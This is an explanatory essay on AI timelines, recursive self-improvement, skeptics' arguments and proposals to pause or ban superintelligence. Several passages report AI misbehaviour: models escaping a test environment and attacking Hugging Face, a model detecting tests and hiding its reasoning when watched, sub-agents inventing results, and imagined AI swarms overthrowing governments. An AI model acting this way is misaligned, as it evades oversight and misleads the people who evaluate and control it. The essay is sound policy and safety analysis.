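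METR's later report of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't show that the loop's strength has passed 1. In the economists' model, a loop of strength s below 1 still speeds up progress, eventually to 1/(1 − s) times the pace it would otherwise have, as long as chips and staff keep growing. A strength of 0.5, for example, doubles the pace. The estimate of just under 0.6 implies that algorithms would improve a bit more than twice as fast, which is close to the two- to threefold rise that Cotra thought necessary to double overall progress. So the loop that Cunningham and colleagues measured could have produced roughly the speed-up METR reported, even with a strength below 1. But that speed-up should build gradually, so its arrival within about a year may mean that the loop is getting stronger.

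Naam's estimate is harder to reconcile with METR's guess that AI caused most of a doubling. If he measured the loop in the same way, its strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2, enough to speed up progress by only 11–25%. He had also seen no sign of faster progress, according to Noah Smith's summary of the debate in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Mowshowitz thought this was a valid reading of the public models, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models had made it untenable. Naam had warned that forecasters keep underestimating AI and that he might be doing the same.

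Even a loop stronger than 1 might not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the work until another part limits further progress. If training has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress might also be confined to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and making code run faster, and be much slower on messier work. In that case the index could rise sharply without AI coming close to beating the best people at everything.

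### Can AI judge what is worth studying?

Human judgment may be one of the bottlenecks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data that no longer resemble its training data. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use for each paper and extra money for computing. They couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

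Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and wrote up the results. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents went wrong in choosing what to do. They started with sensible ideas, close to the human authors' own, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, then wrote a paper claiming that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "proof by example".

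Warnings from other AI systems did not help much. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in about two days and made most of the same mistakes, although it found better data.

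This is the most direct evidence that AI still falls short of human researchers in judgment, but it comes from only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The team's leaders, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, acknowledged that they are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence will arrive soon. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research, and newer models have come out since. Still, METR's November tests, in which models failed to design a single useful evaluation, suggest that newer models than those Kirgis and colleagues used still have this weakness.

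The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects the gap to close suddenly. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years through persistence and a wide knowledge of neighboring fields. The best models now learn quickly wherever a computer can check their answers, and he thinks a computer can check much of AI research. The agents tended to recognize bad work that they couldn't improve, which gives his view some support. If an AI can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use its judgments to train another AI. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer recognized their flaws or would have rejected any paper.

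Companies may not need this kind of judgment as much as the study implies. If most progress comes from improving known measures step by step, AI could greatly speed it up without writing a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

### Are language models the wrong route?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He would rather build systems that learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data and use that knowledge to plan. In talks in 2023, he also argued that a language model's mistakes accumulate as it writes. If each step has a chance e of going wrong and the model can't recover, the chance that n steps all go right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand,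 1,000 steps all go right only 37% of the time.

That argument is now out of date, at least in its simple form, because models can find and correct many of their own mistakes. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the agent in charge caught all five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misreported results. In September OpenAI announced that its models had spent 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. They could hardly have done so if their errors had simply accumulated.

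The psychologist Gary Marcus has made a broader complaint about reliability. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that neural networks needed help from older methods that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. Progress did not stall where he expected, and models have improved enormously since. His complaint still has some merit, because the best models fail at some tasks that a person would not. According to Kirgis and colleagues, they have yet to master a test made up of trick questions. Strong models that could keep notes on what they had learned from a complex board game got no better at it after 30 attempts.

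Models' failure to learn from experience is also the best remaining evidence for LeCun's view. People improve within weeks of starting a new job, but Naam pointed out that today's models need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably as they work. Even if LeCun is right that language models can't reach superintelligence themselves, they could help researchers find a technology that can, and superintelligence could then arrive sooner than he expects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system good only at narrow optimization might discover how to make models that learn from few examples and keep learning while in use.

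### Capability, power and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different argument that superintelligence is far off in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, and people and institutions must reorganize their work around them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has over the world, and think that people can keep control of that power as AI becomes more capable.

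The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) used the atomic bomb to illustrate the gap between intelligence and power. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went to the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. The article argued that AI has done best where feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong. Feedback on a cancer cure is slow, because a trial takes as long as the disease does.

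So far, the economy looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, an essay on Smith's blog, described AI as already smarter than people in many ways but found daily life almost unchanged.

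However, slow adoption in the wider economy may not slow AI research. The companies that build AI can use a new model on the day they finish it, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Some dangers don't depend on adoption either. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The bomb comparison can also be read differently, because Robert Oppenheimer told Congress that there would have been no bomb without the scientists.

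Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There is no record of similar events to count and no accepted theory for calculating the odds, so the estimates are personal judgments expressed as percentages. This is a good reason to distrust any particular figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The lack of precedents also makes it hard to be confident that superintelligence is decades away.

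### Chips, electricity and money

Ord's argument about resources begins with how much computing each improvement takes. He pointed out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the laws which inspired companies to build ever larger models describe very poor returns. According to one of the best known, halving a model's error takes about a million times as much computing. Cunningham and colleagues' figures show a less extreme version of the same pattern. With the same algorithms, ten times as much computing adds about 15 points to a model's index score, roughly a year's progress at the recent pace, and the next 15 points take ten times as much again.

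Companies have kept up by spending more. According to The Korea Times, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect about $760 billion of capital spending this year. Four more doublings would bring that to about $12 trillion, or roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Most of the money AI developers spend still comes from investors rather than customers, so the growth could end much sooner if investors lose confidence. Local opposition is already slowing construction. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data center projects were canceled in the first three months of 2026.

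Better algorithms could reduce the need for chips, but perhaps not by enough. Many of the biggest improvements in algorithms have mainly helped very large models. If that continues, AI researchers could invent better methods that are of little use until someone builds the computers to run them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability stops rising when computing power stops growing.

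These limits are weak evidence about the next year or two, because companies have already paid for many of the chips they will use. More capable AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which creates a second feedback loop besides the one in which AI speeds up AI research. The economic limits are a better argument against steady exponential growth into the 2030s than against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

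### What the skeptics say about a pause

People who think superintelligence is distant disagree about whether to pause frontier AI development. After the 2023 open letter called for a pause, LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued publicly that it was a bad idea. Marcus signed the letter. He thought unreliable systems were a reason for caution, whether or not they were close to human intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized the letter for focusing on speculative dangers at the expense of harms AI was already causing. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents than restrict who can build powerful models.

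Ord still worries about AI despite his doubts about scaling. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated a one in ten chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Someone who accepts both of his views might welcome slower growth in computing because it would give people more time to prepare.

Smith is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but thinks pacing would be of little use against one. He thinks halving the rate of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. In his view, only a complete halt could prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He assumes the extra years would be wasted, which Amodei and others dispute. Smith argues that safety research could not keep up with a sudden explosion, however long its head start. He sees more value in pacing if progress stays steady.

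Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, think that shortages of computing power or diminishing returns might keep progress at its present rate even as AI takes over more of the research. They call slowing AI down a "drastic step" and criticize a proposed ban on data centers because it would also hold back useful applications. Yet they want the American government to prepare now for a narrower kind of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If companies reached that level, it would give them incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work and practical uses of AI.

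Fist and Khan hope the two sides could agree on thresholds of this kind, since much of the disagreement is about whether automation will ever reach the dangerous level. A skeptic who expects the loop to stall gives up little by agreeing to slow down only if it doesn't. The agreement would work only if outsiders could tell when a company had crossed a threshold, and companies currently keep most of the necessary data to themselves.

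## If it has not arrived, is there time to change course?

A halt must take effect before the point of no return, which has no agreed definition and may come earlier than superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that humanity's actions over the next year would have "great consequence", which Common Dreams called a warning about a technological point of no return. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. That deadline is for legislation, and it could pass well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

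An AI could escape human control without being better than people at everything. For example, Christiano fears the overthrow of a government, and in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) he imagines a swarm of AI models attempting it. Even if every AI still obeyed people, chips and methods could spread too widely for any government to enforce a halt. But the point of no return could also come after superintelligence arrives, and the case for pausing late depends on this possibility. A developer might build a superintelligence, keep it contained and still be free to decide whether to release it.

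### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that superintelligence has the same chance, p, of arriving in every year. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is (1 − p)^t. If the median arrival date is m years away, then (1 − p)^m = 1/2, and the chance becomes

2^(−t/m)

The table shows how likely a halt is to take effect in time. The last column assumes that the point of no return comes a year before superintelligence, so a halt that takes three years to arrange takes effect in time only if superintelligence is at least four years away.

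| Median arrival | Chance of arrival each year | Halt takes six months | Halt takes three years | Three years, with the point of no return a year early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 71% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 5 years | 13% | 93% | 66% | 57% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 98% | 90% | 87% |

A halt that takes three years to arrange has a better than even chance of arriving before superintelligence only if the median forecast for superintelligence is more than three years away. For a nine in ten chance, the median must be about 20 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median of 2050 for AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. That implies a chance of about 92%, so by this measure there is still time on their forecast. Metaculus' date of October 2032 for a first general AI system implies about 70%.

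A three-year plan fails on the AI Futures Project's forecast, because a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 implies a median arrival time of roughly a year. The group has also published a much wider range for superintelligence, 1 to 10 years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The plan would be too late at the low end of that range but would finish seven years early at the high end.

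Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. If the median is in that range, a three-year plan has a 35–50% chance of being completed before superintelligence arrives. But Irving doubts a slowdown would take that long to arrange. He thinks fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could bring one about if they agreed. Treaties have often taken decades, however, so the time needed to arrange a halt is about as uncertain as the date of superintelligence.

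A constant yearly chance is a convenient but unrealistic assumption. It implies that after five years without superintelligence, someone with a five-year median should still expect to wait another five. Advances in AI build on one another, so the yearly chance is probably low while models are far from superintelligence and higher when they are close. The table is therefore probably too pessimistic for people with distant forecasts, few of whom would put the chance of superintelligence in the next 12 months as high as 3.4%. It may be too optimistic for people confident that superintelligence will arrive within two years, who would leave much less than 12.5% for later dates.

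Many people don't know which forecasters to believe. Someone who gives equal weight to median forecasts of one year and 20 years gets a 51% chance that a three-year plan is in time. That figure is the average of a case in which the plan is nearly hopeless and one in which it is fairly safe. A government in this position would want some measure it could use within months, even if it also began work on a treaty.

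The calculation also treats the arrival date as fixed, though people can change it. If slowing development moved the median arrival from two years away to four, the chance that a three-year plan succeeds would rise from 35% to 59%. Christiano's reasoning is similar. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later.

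### Why act early?

Preparation is slow, and much of it must start before the danger is obvious. Holden Karnofsky, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that the world was not ready for AI powerful enough to transform it. He saw a more than 10% chance of such AI within a few years, and thought it unrealistic to expect adequate protection by then. Companies might need years to secure their models against theft. Nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend would come, so even decades might not be enough.

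If the choice had been his alone, Karnofsky would have had the whole world pause at once. Developers would have stopped making AI generally more capable and stopped work on the chips and algorithms that contribute to this. They would have resumed once it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stopped again before the next step. He thought this process could reasonably last for decades.

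He was much less sure about campaigning for a pause, because he feared that governments would adopt only part of it. A ban on large training runs that did not also restrict chips and algorithms could lead to a sudden leap in capability. He guessed that an American moratorium set by law, with broad public support, would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first. He expected a pause based on executive orders to do harm if the next president was likely to cancel them.

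Karnofsky's compromise was for companies to commit in advance to pausing under stated conditions. Skeptics could accept this because they expect those conditions to be far off or easy to handle. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those ties make his preference for an immediate worldwide pause more striking, but they are also a reason to scrutinize a compromise that let the companies continue.

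Others have since made similar points about preparation. Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI* reports that David Dalrymple, of the British research funding agency ARIA, said that, given the economic pressure, the science needed to guarantee that AI is reliable was unlikely to arrive in time. He concluded that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage. In Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), a columnist who follows both AI research and government policy asked why so many plans seem to assume that decades remain.

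Delay also makes a halt harder. Each year adds more chips, data centers and businesses that depend on AI, and makes AI companies richer. Published methods cannot be withdrawn. Karnofsky added that a thief who copied a model could later make it more dangerous with better post-training, so training even slightly stronger models adds to the risk. If AI takes over AI research during 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, capability could rise fastest while governments are still negotiating.

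### Why wait?

One argument for delaying a pause is that current models are too weak to learn much from. Amodei raised this objection to the 2023 letter, though Karnofsky thought that year that people could already learn a huge amount from the models they had. Amodei now sees more value in extra time, but the same argument can justify waiting for still stronger models.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) turned that reasoning into a mathematical model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared humanity to a patient with a fatal illness who is considering risky surgery. He assumed that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life as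 long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

Waiting can make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let h₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, h₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful launch, p₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and k the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The delay that gives people the most expected years is

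(1/k) × ln[p₀(h₀ + k) / (h₀ − h₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

With a starting risk of 50%, roughly Christiano's figure for AI built as fast and as easily as possible, the formula gives a delay of about seven years if safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year. By then the risk has fallen to about 10%. If safety work cuts the risk by 90% a year, 20 months is enough. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the formula gives no delay, because waiting would cause more deaths than it prevents. Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace.

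Bostrom then dropped the assumption of steady progress on safety. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it does, they can study AGI itself and use it to help with their work, which he expects to produce a "safety windfall". He imagined very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. He summarizes the best plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": it is often best to pause for months or a few years after AGI exists but before its full release, and sometimes also to speed up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

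The result depends heavily on his assumptions. If superintelligence left people with an average of 60 years to live instead of 1,400, the acceptable risk in the simplest version would fall from 97% to 33%. He also counts only people who are alive now. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he noted that he had set aside an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, and that a full answer would have to include other factors. The acceptable risk is much lower in a model that puts more weight on humanity's survival. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

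In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström rejects the conclusion of Bostrom's paper, which he calls an argument for accelerating AI. He finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's model counts, and he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom does not claim that the model settles policy. He accepts that nobody fully controls the timing, and he lists many ways a real pause could go wrong.

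A late pause also requires people to stop when stopping is hardest. They must recognize that they are close to the danger, halt before they reach it, and keep the power to halt until then. Their rivals may be only months behind, and the system they want to study may be able to deceive them. If the point of no return comes before AGI, waiting until AGI to pause would be too late.

Pausing early also has risks. Bostrom worries that people would find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one that was needed, or that unheeded warnings would discredit those who gave them. The second fear has not yet come true. Developers ignored the 2023 letter and no catastrophe followed, yet calls for a pause are louder in 2026. Wasted goodwill is a real loss, but people can regain it, unlike the chance to pause before a point of no return.

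### Will there be a clear warning?

Anyone who plans to pause later needs a sign that the time has come. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME, Irving (2026) argued that the main disagreements about AI's dangers will not end until it is too late to change course. He put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, a rough figure meant to reflect how many basic questions remain open. He wants to pause now because he thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

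Irving believes that an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Hiding its thoughts would also make the other three harder to notice. There are early signs of this problem. Rodriguez reported that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it.

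The case for waiting on test results is weaker if a system can recognize tests and behave well during them. In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers test the finished system repeatedly, and its chance of failing each test equals its true chance of causing a catastrophe. The most dangerous systems therefore fail often, and people delay launching them. A system that recognizes tests could be very dangerous and still pass.

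An accident might be harder to miss than a test result. But *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, because a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to shut it down. It therefore advises people to react to the warnings they already have. If the argument is right, people could plausibly treat the disaster as a fault in one product and fix only that.

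A warning is useful only if it leads to effective action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examined AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and found it quite plausible that no such event would bring an adequate response. The attack on Hugging Face in July alarmed many people, but it did not stop frontier development.

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* is more hopeful, and points out that sudden shocks have changed institutions before. Its example is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. But the United States responded to Sputnik by building rockets faster, and a frightening demonstration of AI by a rival country could similarly lead it to build AI faster.

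## What have the calls for a halt asked for?

People who don't want to wait for a clear warning have been publishing demands since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, released the open letter asking for a six-month pause. In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for a prohibition. Two campaign groups, PauseAI and ControlAI, have written longer plans. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined a pause and a prohibition in one bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. On November 30 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed their own limits.

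| Call | What must stop | Who is bound | For how long | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI developers | At least six months | The date | Developers, or governments if developers are slow |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | Open-ended | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Not stated |
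| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems | All countries, by treaty | Open-ended | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | An international agency |
| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | Development of superintelligence and of some systems that could lead to it | All countries, eventually | 20 years | The date | National regulators, then international bodies |
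| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | People and companies under American law | Permanently | Nothing | A new federal department and the courts |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | People and companies under American law | Open-ended | A fully staffed department with clear rules | A new federal department and the courts |
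| Amodei, November 2026: waiting period | Use of a much stronger new model to improve later ones | Frontier developers under American law | 60–90 days per model | The date, unless the regulator extends it | A federal agency |
| Amodei, November 2026: capability rule | Training and deployment of models at set levels of capability | Frontier developers under American law | Open-ended | Adequate safeguards | A federal agency |
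| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Moving to the next level of capability | The whole industry | Open-ended at each level | Proof of protection against that level's risks | Not stated |

The 2023 letter and PauseAI's plan call for pauses, the Statement and ControlAI's plan call for prohibitions, and the Sanders–Casar bill contains one of each. Amodei proposes pacing, though his capability rule could stop a particular model for a long time. Altman and Brockman's plan is closest to pacing as long as developers keep passing the tests, but it would halt development at the level already reached if nobody could pass the next one.

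### From a date to a condition

The 2023 letter, which appeared a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, asked for a six-month pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the six months, the companies were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Amodei's complaint that nobody could say what the time was for is therefore a little unfair, although six months was very short for the job. Sanders quoted the letter at length in his office's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a separate bill to stop the construction of new AI data centers.

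More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and wanted an indefinite pause. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that the company was not yet training GPT-5. No developer paused, no government intervened, and Musk launched his own AI company within months. The letter did make governments and the public pay more attention to the risks.

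The Statement on Superintelligence dropped the date and the reference to a particular model. It asked for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Its signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the businessman Richard Branson and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement is a single sentence and leaves out enforcement, which makes it easier for such a mixed group to sign than a detailed plan.

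Those omissions matter if anyone tries to turn the Statement into law. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and AI researchers disagree so much about the danger that a consensus might take decades. Many signatories would accept a wait that long. A bigger weakness is that a ban on superintelligence alone restrains nobody until a developer gets close to building it, and developers may not know when they are close. A limit on training would apply immediately, but it would also restrict systems that may be harmless.

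PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants to limit training through a treaty under which an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would have to approve large training runs. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a 20-year prohibition on superintelligence and aims to restrict development earlier by also banning AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its environment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would restrict both training and research. In Britain, Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced a private member's bill in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence. Such bills seldom become law without the government's help.

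### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), its permanent ban would cover systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It would also cover systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whether or not they are better than people at anything else.

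The first definition had been much broader three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. That would have banned AGI as well. The September 23 press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

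Neither summary specifies which humans to compare the system with. If the standard is an ordinary adult, prosecutors might argue that the ban already covers today's best models. If it is the best expert in each field, a developer could get very close to superintelligence before the ban applied. The second kind of system, one that could overthrow a government, is hard to test for because letting an AI try would be unsafe.

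The pause does not depend on these definitions. It would start at once for "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at about 40% of their peak speed would perform that many in roughly a month. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose systemic risks. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twice the threshold, so the bill's limit would be close to the 2023 letter's, even though companies have since built far stronger models.

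Stan reports that the pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition requires anyone to show that advanced AI is safe. A president could end the pause early by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

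The bill would also restrict systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions, and reports that Casar described the restriction as a ban. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A strict ban on models that deceive people could also cover systems already in use, since researchers have often caught current models doing so.

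Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* specifies that this applies to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, who recklessly break the law. Companies could lose their assets and intellectual property, and could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. The department could order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it.

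Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict have endorsed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Speaking for himself, Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. But the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban, and its chief executive wanted "a more measured approach".

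The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it was still in committee in early November. The day before the bill's introduction, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence". Casar has also met resistance from people, including some in the technology industry, who oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would start the domestic pause immediately and require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements with other countries, so American developers could be stopped for years before any foreign rival was.

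### What people inside the companies want

Some scientists inside the industry agreed with Sanders's diagnosis, if not his remedy. According to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), he cited a July warning from more than 1,000 scientists at the top AI companies, apparently the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Sanders thought this justified an immediate pause. The letter's title suggests a milder measure, and Amodei gave his essay of September 12 almost the same title.

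That essay set out three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk also supported the idea.

By November 30, Amodei was asking Congress to adopt five principles as law, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Companies would assess the risks before each new training run, internal use of a model, and release. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent assessors would have the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The last two principles would limit how fast AI improves itself and slow the most powerful models.

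The limit on self-improvement includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would apply only when a new model was significantly more powerful, with narrow exceptions for work such as safety. Staff could continue their research with the previous model, losing only the extra help the new one could have given them. Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which slow a chain reaction. The regulator could extend the wait considerably, and this power may matter more than the initial number of days.

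The effect of the wait also depends on what counts as "significantly more powerful". A company could release many small improvements, none of which triggered the wait, and end up with a much stronger model. Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay assumed no exemption for small improvements, so a law with one would probably cause a shorter delay.

For the final principle, Amodei considered a legal limit on the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, and a ban on training and deploying models at certain levels of capability without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second and would let the regulator set the levels. Computing power is easier to measure, but limiting it would treat dangerous and harmless models of the same size alike. Capability levels require reliable tests, and some models can already detect when they are being tested.

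OpenAI's plan shares this weakness. Altman and Brockman want "flexible limits" on how far a superintelligence may exceed people, which would rise as safety methods improve. Before moving to the next level, a company would have to prove that it had protected itself against that level's risks, starting with the risk that humans can't see and understand what the model is doing. They worry that even a model that follows instructions could become uncontrollable once people no longer understand its decisions, according to Business Standard.

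To track how intelligent a model is, OpenAI proposes perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next at each of N places, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The result depends on the chosen text and on how a model divides words into pieces. A shared standard could fix that, but a limit based on perplexity could still miss some of the most worrying progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

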